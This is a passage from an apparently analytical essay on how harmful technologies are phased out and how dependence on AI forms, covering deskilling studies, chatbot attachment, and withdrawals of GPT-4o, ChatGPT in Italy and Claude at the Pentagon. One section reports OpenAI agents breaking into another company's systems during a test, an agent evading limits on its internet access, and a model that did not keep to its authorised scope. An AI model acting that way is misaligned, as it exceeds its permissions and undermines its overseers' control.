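Chemical companies facing a lawsuit over vinyl chloride hired a business historian, Philip Scranton, who accused the book of bias and careless use of evidence. Their lawyers also subpoenaed five of the book's peer reviewers. Scranton was working for the defendants and Markowitz for the plaintiffs, so neither was disinterested. A broader weakness is that lawsuits bring out the files of companies that somebody chose to sue. Those files are good evidence of what managers knew, but not of how much sooner a regulator would have acted on the same knowledge.

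Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) follows a small group of American physicists, including Frederick Seitz and Fred Singer. Members of the group disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain, ozone and climate, most of which were outside their own fields. A company can defend its product by keeping a scientific argument going, even if it never wins. This is fairly cheap, and reporters who give both sides equal space help. One tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway think the physicists were moved more by hostility to government regulation than by money.

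The sociologist Reiner Grundmann thought the book well researched, but objected that it attributed inaction largely to a few contrarians, as if policy would otherwise follow from scientific agreement. Nicolas Nierenberg and two colleagues disputed Oreskes's account of a 1983 National Academy report on climate. Nierenberg's father, one of the physicists in the book, had chaired the committee that wrote the report.

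The histories of CFCs and German coal support Grundmann's objection. Singer and others also disputed the science of ozone, yet CFCs had the shortest lag of the four technologies. Organised denial of climate science has been much less common in Germany than in the United States, but Germany may still be burning coal in the late 2030s. Doubt probably delays action most when the harm is slow and hard to trace, and when giving up the product is so expensive that people want the doubters to be right.

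Industry can also often support its case by quoting scientists it doesn't pay. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to early action partly to vested interests and partly to scientists who insist on very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

### What research on phase-outs can tell us

In *Phase-out*, Trencher, Rinscheid and colleagues took a broader approach, reviewing fifty years of research on planned withdrawals. They searched the Scopus database for English-language papers published by the end of 2021 whose title, abstract or keywords mentioned a phase-out, a policy, and either the environment, sustainability or climate. They kept 870 of the 1,099 results. Three researchers recorded each paper's phase-out target, the reasons for the phase-out, and the industries, policies and regions involved, relying mainly on titles,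 abstracts and keywords.

About 61 percent of the papers covered substances such as lead or pesticides, and 31 percent covered technologies such as nuclear plants. The oldest, from 1970, describes American utilities closing coal plants early and switching to nuclear power because of air pollution. Slightly more than half of the papers discussed particular policies. The most common were laws, mandatory standards and binding treaties, which have made up around half of all policy mentions since about 2000. Voluntary agreements came up much less often, mostly in connection with hazardous chemicals.

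The review doesn't show whether binding rules work fastest, because it counts what researchers write about and doesn't measure speed. Trencher and colleagues also report a shortage of knowledge about which policies work better than others. Many of the papers concern withdrawals that are still under way. More than a quarter date from 2020 and 2021, and 56 percent of those discuss phase-outs as a response to climate change.

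The review is more informative about which countries adopt phase-outs. Studies of coal find that competitive electricity markets, carbon pricing and public pressure make a phase-out more likely, while coal mining, state-owned markets and weak environmental regulation make it less likely. Countries are most likely to announce an end to gasoline cars when they expect their own carmakers to gain from electric ones. The large American refiners and DuPont similarly supported restrictions once they had invested in alternatives. The review also offers little evidence that a phase-out is easier when it affects only a few industries.

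The same team's companion review, in Koretsky and Stegmaier's collection, sorts policies by the problem they address. International agreements account for 53 percent of the policy mentions in papers about ozone, and domestic rules for 46 percent in papers about human health. In papers about climate, economic measures, international agreements and government planning each account for around a quarter. The CFC phase-out, the fastest of the four withdrawals, was therefore also the one most closely tied to a binding international timetable. But substitutes for CFCs were easier to find than substitutes for fossil fuels, so the timetable can't fully explain why the phase-out was faster.

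### Products that left quickly

Leaded gasoline, asbestos and CFCs became famous partly because they did so much harm before anyone stopped them. Historians who study mainly slow withdrawals will find plenty of reasons for slowness, but they can't tell whether fast withdrawals happened under the same conditions. The phase-out review by Trencher and colleagues has a similar gap. They deliberately left "ban" out of their search terms and excluded phase-outs undertaken only for health reasons, so their review would miss a dangerous medicine withdrawn overnight.

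Thalidomide was such a medicine. The West German company Grünenthal sold it from 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In mid-November 1961 a paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, told the company that he suspected the drug of causing severe limb defects in babies. Grünenthal withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks, and its British distributor did the same in early December. By then thalidomide had injured thousands of babies.

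The length of this delay also depends on which harm it is measured from. At the end of 1960, a doctor reported in a British medical journal that adult patients had nerve damage, and the company kept selling the drug for almost eleven more months.

Grünenthal disputed the evidence, much as the lead and asbestos companies had. But the birth defects appeared within months of exposure and were unusual enough for doctors to notice. Patients could switch to another sedative the next day, and no other products or systems depended on thalidomide. This fits the view that slow harm and dependence cause the long delays, but one example can't establish it, because drugs differ from fuels and building materials in many other ways.

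### False alarms

Fast action is only desirable if the warning is right. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe the search for false alarms that opened the second *Late lessons* volume. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged examples. A case counted as a false alarm only if it involved actual regulation and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the suspected risk was absent.

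Only four of the 88 cases passed. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. In others, regulators had never acted. For example, no government banned the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine over its supposed link with autism.

The most expensive of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of swine flu and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, at a cost of $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million people had been vaccinated when officials suspended the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases of the nerve disease and six deaths. The swine flu epidemic never came. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer,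 which would have been much easier to reverse.

The other three false alarms were a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned, a 1977 requirement to put warning labels on saccharin, and years of reluctance to approve food irradiation. None of the four resembles a ban on something people depended on. The closest is the US Food and Drug Administration's 1968 decision to withdraw its approval of irradiated bacon.

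Four false alarms out of 88 cases is about 5 percent, but the true figure could be much higher because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. If every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, the false alarms would rise to about 38 percent. The 88 cases are also all complaints about overregulation, so neither percentage measures how often early warnings in general are wrong.

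Mobile phones are one of the unsettled cases, and the European Environment Agency itself issued a warning about them in 2007. In 2012 Gee thought the evidence that they might cause head cancers was tentative but had grown stronger. A 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. Few governments had restricted phones, so the case would not count as a false alarm under Hansen and Tickner's definition even if phones are safe.

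A mistaken alarm can also prolong dependence on something worse. The risk analyst John Graham argued that American caution about nuclear power after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island left the country deeply dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors by late 1975, as borrowing costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. This is a good answer to the claim that the accident stopped nuclear construction, but it is less convincing as a defence of caution in general, because tighter safety rules were one reason reactors were becoming so expensive.

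## How dependence on AI is forming

Most published figures about AI measure how much companies spend on it or how many people use it, not how hard it would be to stop using it. A clinic that uses a program twice a week may find it harder to stop than an office that uses a chatbot every day, if nobody at the clinic can still do the job by hand. Four things could make stopping harder: investment, changes in how people work, loss of skill, and personal attachment.

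Most of the recent growth is in generative AI, which produces text, computer code or images on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are the best-known examples.

### Data centres, debt and short-lived chips

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. They expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. These totals include Amazon's spending on warehouses, so not all of the money is for AI.

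The spending has outgrown the cash these companies generate from their operations. The four companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion in the latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

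Much of the money buys chips, which soon become obsolete. Large technology companies usually write off their servers over five or six years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, and some investors think AI chips have an even shorter useful life. The buildings that house the chips can last for decades, as power plants do.

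Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre: $6 billion on chips that last five years and $4 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 25. If everything loses value evenly over its life, closing the centre on its first day would waste $10 billion, but closing it five years later, when the chips need replacing, would waste only $3.2 billion. Closing a $10 billion coal plant with a 40-year life after five years would waste $8.75 billion. In practice, companies buy chips continuously, so a ban would always waste some new ones.

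Schön and colleagues argue that AI infrastructure is long-lived, expensive, and costly to change once built. This applies more to the buildings and grid connections than to the chips. The debt can also far outlast the chips. Some of the bonds Meta sold in October 2025 have 40-year terms, so lenders will have a stake in the company's income long after it has scrapped the equipment.

These investments make it expensive to give up AI as a whole, but they are a weaker reason to keep any particular system. If a government banned one harmful model, its owner could run another on the same chips.

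Investors might also force companies to cut AI spending without any ban. In a November 2026 Bank of America survey reported by PYMNTS, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months.

### Having a tool and needing it

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until late 2025 it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent of firms said yes. When it began asking about use in any business function, about 18 percent said yes, and that share rose to 22 percent over the next eight months. The new wording therefore raised the figure more than those eight months of growth did. The survey counts a firm as a user whether one employee drafts emails with a chatbot or a program handles every customer complaint, so the increase is evidence of wider use but not of dependence.

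PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. None planned to cut their AI budget and 73 percent expected to raise it, although many thought the payoff was years away. These plans could reflect dependence, but they could equally reflect optimism or fear of falling behind competitors.

Software developers have gone furthest in relying on AI. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few percent before February 2025. This is a company's figure about its own product. Even if it is accurate, most of Anthropic's engineers could presumably go back to writing code themselves, though more slowly, because they were writing nearly all of it about 15 months earlier. A bigger obstacle to giving up Claude might be having to maintain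 a large amount of code that nobody on the staff wrote.

Outages are better evidence of dependence, because they take the tool away from people who were expecting to use it. *AIDA* (2026) is a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI suppliers. It compares them with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated trading programs leave a record. During OpenAI outages, developers released about a third fewer new trading programs than usual, though the uncertainty range runs from 6 to 52 percent. Programs already running kept trading at 99 percent of their normal rate during outages at any supplier.

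Releases rose to roughly twice their usual level after service returned, though that estimate is imprecise. The developers seem to have postponed their work. Someone who expects the tool back by the afternoon may wait even if they could write the program without it, so the response to a short outage reflects convenience as much as dependence.

Evidence from a longer interruption in access to AI is mixed. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that novice developers' output fell 15.2 percent under a national ban on ChatGPT, but *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites research in which less experienced developers did more and better work without AI.

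An organisation can have the legal right and physical means to switch off a system but still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests keeping independent backup systems and human experts, and testing the changeover in advance. A firm would learn much more about its dependence by running its payroll without AI for a week than by only counting how many employees use AI.

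### Integrating AI early

Some dependence may be deliberate. Widder and Hicks argue in *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* that manufacturers and investors try to make a new technology indispensable by building it into existing systems, often before it is ready. The more deeply it is built in, the harder it is to remove, so even a poor product can become entrenched. They compare AI with IBM's early office computers, for which the company rearranged its customers' offices and working methods.

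This would be a sensible strategy for a seller. Suppose an AI tool saves a firm a net $50,000 a year, and removing it would cost $200,000 because staff have rebuilt their procedures around it. If the seller raises the price by $60,000 a year, the firm loses $10,000 a year by keeping the tool, but it would take 20 years to recover the cost of removing it. The same $200,000 would discourage the firm from removing the tool if it turned out to be harmful.

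IBM's history is good evidence that early integration can have this effect, but weaker evidence of what today's AI companies intend. These companies also put AI into word processors and email because their customers work there. Widder and Hicks also ask whether the hype was always meant to fail, after making somebody a profit and entrenching the infrastructure, but they don't claim to know. Their description of a deflating bubble was premature. Their sources run to mid-2024, and Fitzgerald's four companies spent almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2024.

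Competition between AI companies would solve only part of this problem. A firm that can easily switch between suppliers' models is less exposed to price rises, but it may still be unable to work without AI.

### Experiments on skill

Deskilling would make AI harder to give up, because people would have to retrain. Bastani and colleagues tested for deskilling in 2025 with about 1,000 high-school students, who practised mathematics either with unrestricted access to OpenAI's GPT-4 or without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that the students with GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam that everyone took unaided. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a tutoring version, which guided students instead of simply giving answers, largely removed the harm.

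*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. In the first experiment, adults worked through 12 fraction problems, some of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

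That comparison was flawed because the researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone beforehand with three easy problems and kept 585 people. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The effect on performance is therefore probably real, but much smaller than the first experiment suggests.

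How people used the assistant seems to matter as well. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who had never had the assistant. People chose how to use the assistant, though the two groups had done about equally well beforehand.

These experiments are better evidence of missed practice than of lost skill, because the people without AI had just spent the session practising. The same is true of a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar set of software tools. Missed practice could still create dependence, though more slowly, because a firm whose new staff never learn to work without AI loses that ability when its older staff retire.

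Employers may not notice that workers are becoming dependent on AI. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people scored higher with AI than they did alone afterwards. Working alone, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

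### The Polish endoscopists

The main evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI programs mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. The paper compares 795 examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months after.

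Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of laboratory-confirmed adenomas, so the changes are more comparable between the two countries than the levels are. These are the percentages of examinations in which doctors found at least one growth:

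| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4 | 25.3 | 22.4 (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 (AI withdrawn) |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 (AI withdrawn) |

The Polish doctors' unaided detection rate fell by about a fifth, which is too much to attribute to chance. But more than the use of AI had changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations as before. The doctors may have seen patients with fewer adenomas, or examined them more hurriedly. Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every other difference.

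The middle column of the table also complicates the deskilling explanation. Even with AI, the Polish doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the AI didn't make up for the skill they had lost, or something else lowered detection in those months.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If so, the problem may be attention, which should be easier to recover than skill.

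Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argue that the result is not a reason to retreat from AI. They describe the change as "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors practise less at what the AI does well and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. This advice is reasonable, but it accepts that doctors may get worse at detection without AI. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

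The Norwegian study is the closest to such a trial, although it had no randomised control group. It found no significant change in unaided detection after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the loss may fade once people stop using it. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

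The Norwegian result is less reliable for the less experienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, and all of them had gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally, but it studied only six doctors. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

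### Lost skill as a cost of leaving

If people do lose skills, the loss could keep a whole profession reliant on AI. Lambiotte (2026) models this mathematically in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. In the model, each worker has a skill level between 0 and 1, which is also the value of their unaided output. AI-assisted output has a fixed value, *b*, for every worker. Skill grows with unaided practice and fades with reliance on AI, and workers tend to copy colleagues who are doing better.

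A profession of experts adopts AI only if *b* is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, a worker who gives it up starts with almost no skill and does badly, so few colleagues follow before that worker goes back to AI. Under one set of assumptions, the profession returns to unaided work only if *b* falls below 0.32. If low prices raise *b* to 1.1 for long enough that everyone adopts AI, and *b* then falls to 0.6, the workers keep using AI and each produce 0.6, although they would each produce 1 if they had kept their skills.

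Switching away from AI gets harder the longer people have used it. The difficulty depends on how quickly they can relearn the skill, not on how quickly they forgot it. If they relearn twice as fast, the profession returns to unaided work once *b* falls below 0.49 instead of 0.32. The Norwegian study is encouraging on this point, but few researchers have measured how quickly people relearn.

Lambiotte's model has no data behind it, and it assumes that experts get no more out of AI than beginners do. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes further, concluding from another model that a society that delegated a task for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover the ability. Societies have trained new professions much faster, so the figure probably reflects the model's assumptions. The paper more persuasively suggests that people do some work without AI, such as one day in five, to keep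 their skills.

Kim, Lee and colleagues apply the argument to whole countries in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They define AI lock-in as excessive reliance that erodes people's skills and ability to function independently, and leaves society vulnerable if AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They argue that this is already happening to individuals, societies and nations, and that a service failure or a geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. AI safety researchers have mostly studied how to make systems behave as intended and how to regulate their effects on society, and the paper calls for them to study dependence as well.

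They support this with detailed scenarios, ranging from one person's loss of skill to the failure of national infrastructure, and suggest precautions at each level. The scenarios are useful for planning but can't show how likely such failures are. The experiments on skill support the claim about individuals, at least those still learning, but not the claim that whole nations are already locked in.

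Kim and colleagues worry mainly that AI might suddenly become unavailable, whereas dependence lock-in means that people keep using AI despite its harms. But both problems are worse when nobody can do the work without AI, and the same precautions would help with both.

### Attachment to chatbots

Some people would miss the chatbot itself, not just the work it does. Companion apps encourage this attachment by letting users have a relationship with an invented character. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. That is evidence of wide use, but teenagers who tried a companion only once may not miss it.

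OpenAI's figures suggest that strong attachment is much rarer. In October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this would be around 1.2 million people. OpenAI designed the measure itself, and users of companion apps are probably more attached on average.

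It is hard to tell whether chatbots cause emotional dependence or attract people who are already lonely. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed about 1,000 people who were asked to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. The study also had no group without a chatbot.

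Attachment makes stopping harder because another product may not be an acceptable substitute. A programmer can switch to a different model and do the same job, but someone who is fond of a particular AI companion loses it even if the replacement works better. This is why users have protested when companies retired or altered a chatbot. Mancur Olson's argument about lobbying implies that these few devoted users are more likely to organise against a withdrawal than the many people who use a chatbot occasionally.

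## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn or suspended

Withdrawing an AI system, whether a company or a government does it, tests how much users depend on it, and the test lasts longer than an outage. Its difficulty depends on whether people lose one model, everything from one supplier, AI for one kind of use, or AI in general. People who lose a model or a supplier can usually switch to another AI, but those who lose AI for a whole task have to do the work another way.

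Most of the well-documented cases involve one model, service or supplier:

| What people lost | Who stopped it | How long it lasted | What users did | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model: GPT-4o | OpenAI, August 2025 | Up to five days | Protested online | Yes, for paying users |
| One model: GPT-4o | OpenAI, February 2026 | Still in force | Petitioned and campaigned | No |
| One service: ChatGPT | Italy's data protection authority, April 2023 | About four weeks | Some got around the block | Yes |
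| One supplier: Anthropic | US Defense Department, from February 2026 | Still in force | Moved to rival models, did some work by hand | Not for defence work |
| One kind of use: AI-written answers on a programming forum | Stack Overflow | Still in force in mid-2024 | Could ask a chatbot directly | No |
| AI in general | Nobody on a comparable scale | | | |

### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and an update in spring 2025 made it warmer and more flattering. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Thousands of users protested on Reddit and X, and within five days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026).

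Some of the protesters had lost a tool they had spent months refining instructions for and building routines around, and others had lost a companion. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, studied nearly 1,500 posts on X from around that week. A third described the chatbot as more than a tool, and 22 percent described it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. These percentages cover only people who were upset enough to post, not all ChatGPT users. Lai also found that posts calling the change "forced" or "imposed" made twice as many claims about rights and consent, so part of the anger was probably about having no say in the change.

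OpenAI tried again five months later, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it went ahead, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but Clubic points out that this is still 800,000 people out of 800 million. If only paying subscribers could still choose the model, the share among them must have been higher.

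The August protest therefore kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months. When OpenAI withdrew it in February, users had two weeks' notice, and the newer models were closer substitutes because OpenAI had added friendlier styles and adjustable warmth. It is hard to know how much either change helped, because most users had already stopped using GPT-4o.

OpenAI also faced wrongful-death lawsuits, several of them over people who had talked at length with GPT-4o about plans for suicide. These lawsuits are allegations, and OpenAI said it retired the model because of low use, so this isn't a clear case of a company withdrawing a model because of harm. But it suggests that if a chatbot harms people who have become emotionally dependent on it, some of the strongest objections to removing it may come from those same people.

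GPT-4o is still used to some extent through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models. OpenAI planned to switch off the oldest API version on 23 October 2026 and leave others running, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says the model will leave the API on 14 January 2027, eleven months after it left ChatGPT. It advises website owners to check whether their plugins run on GPT-4o mini, a smaller version that will be withdrawn at the same time. Some of these owners may depend on a model they did not choose themselves.

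The campaign has changed its aim too. On 7 October one long-standing supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that the company wouldn't have to keep running the model for supporters. 量子位 reports that he did not ask for the training data or methods. If OpenAI agreed, nobody could fully withdraw the model afterwards, whatever the courts decided about its harms.

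Users also object to losing models less unusual than GPT-4o. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) describes complaints in November 2026 from fans of GPT-5.6, who called its coming retirement "painful" and thought its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. Such complaints are weak evidence of lock-in, since OpenAI retires models regularly.

### Models that users never had

When a company pauses training, users keep the models already on sale. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In September it paused more work on its most capable models because an agent had got around limits on its internet access.

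Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The public had never used it, so shelving it broke nobody's software. OpenAI avoided Collingridge's dilemma here because it found a reason to stop the model in testing, while stopping it was still easy.

OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6.2 by 24 November, so customers didn't wait long for a newer model. The release doesn't prove that OpenAI had resumed all its paused training, since it may have trained GPT-6.2 before the pause.

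Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was also briefly suspended in 2026. A short suspension, like an outage, is a weak test of lock-in because users can postpone their work or use another model for a while.

### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, about four months after its launch, because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

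The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. They compared changes in Italian users' activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with changes in nearby countries. If output fell only in Italy, the ban was the likely cause.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers who listed an organisation on their profile were around 50 percent less likely to publish a release on each of two working days. The rate then recovered. Releases are finished versions of software that others can download. About 2.4 percent of these users published one on a given day, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. The paper described this as a fall in output, but three broader measures of the users' activity showed no significant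 change.

A larger study has since replaced that paper. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, covered more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it. These are the main results:

| Users | What they did that day | Average share of users | Estimated effect of the ban (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Any productive work on code | 23.1% | +0.6 (could be chance) |
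| Less experienced | Any productive work on code | 23.4% | +1.9 (weak evidence) |
| Experienced | Any productive work on code | 22.9% | −0.8 (could be chance) |
| All | Closed a reported problem | 1.4% | −0.5 (unlikely to be chance) |

The estimate in the first row is precise enough to make a fall of more than about one percentage point unlikely. The ban seemed to slow one routine task, closing reported problems, by about a third. Less experienced users got more done without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. *Beyond Code* reports the opposite, a fall in novices' output, so the effect on beginners is still uncertain. "Less experienced" is also a rough label, since it means only that someone had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later.

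If beginners really did better without ChatGPT, the most likely reason is that it had been giving them bad code. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. They also consider the simpler explanation that ChatGPT distracted beginners.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a weak test of how much programmers depended on AI. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, as well as rival chatbots from Anthropic and Google. Searches for virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, jumped within days, although many employers forbid the use of these networks. The ban also came before most people had had time to reorganise their work around ChatGPT. The episode is good evidence that Italian programmers did not depend much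 on one chatbot in April 2023, but we can infer little from it about programmers whose AI now writes most of their code.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The largest test of dependence on one supplier began on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He told them to stop "immediately", but Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also announced a six-month phase-out. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

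Officials were dropping Claude because of a contract dispute, and many of the people using it wanted to keep it. The case is therefore a good test of how hard it is to switch away from an AI system, but not of whether an organisation would give up one it had found to be harmful.

On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in defence work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The deadline fell around the end of August.

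Claude had been the first AI model approved for classified military networks, so the Pentagon had no approved rival ready on those networks. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

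Claude was also part of other software. The data company Palantir runs Maven, a system that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. Maven relied on instructions and automated workflows that people had built with Claude's coding tool, so Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild some of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, according to Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026).

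Some staff went back to older methods in the meantime. One official said people were using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, a job they had been giving Claude. They could evidently still do the work, but the official called the change wasteful.

Others delayed. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. A fixed date can help people leave a technology together, but only if they believe the date will hold. Anyone who switched quickly risked having to switch back if the two sides settled.

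Some contractors moved much faster. Capital Brief reported within days of the announcement that defence technology companies were already replacing Claude, because they were strict about the terms of their military contracts. A firm that used Claude as a separate tool could replace it fairly easily, but the contracts lawyer Franklin Turner says in Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon* (2026) that most vendors would find it really hard to certify that their whole supply chain was free of Anthropic.

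An internal Pentagon memo also let units apply to keep Claude beyond the deadline for critical national security work if "no viable alternative exists". Each request needed approval from senior leaders and a plan for reducing the risk. The memo gave priority to removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The Montreal Protocol had similar exemptions for essential uses of CFCs.

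Accounts conflict about how far the transition had gone. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's research and engineering, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and Maven had changed over months earlier. He called the transition "great" and said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, quotes several people who said the department was still using Claude around the end of September, including in operations against Iran.

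Michael had good reason to describe the change as a success, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors who specialise in AI, so neither account is neutral. The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. That was about five weeks after the deadline and just over seven months after Trump's order, which is much less time than Saunders estimated certification would take. The department was also fighting a war for much of that time, which made mistakes in switching more dangerous.

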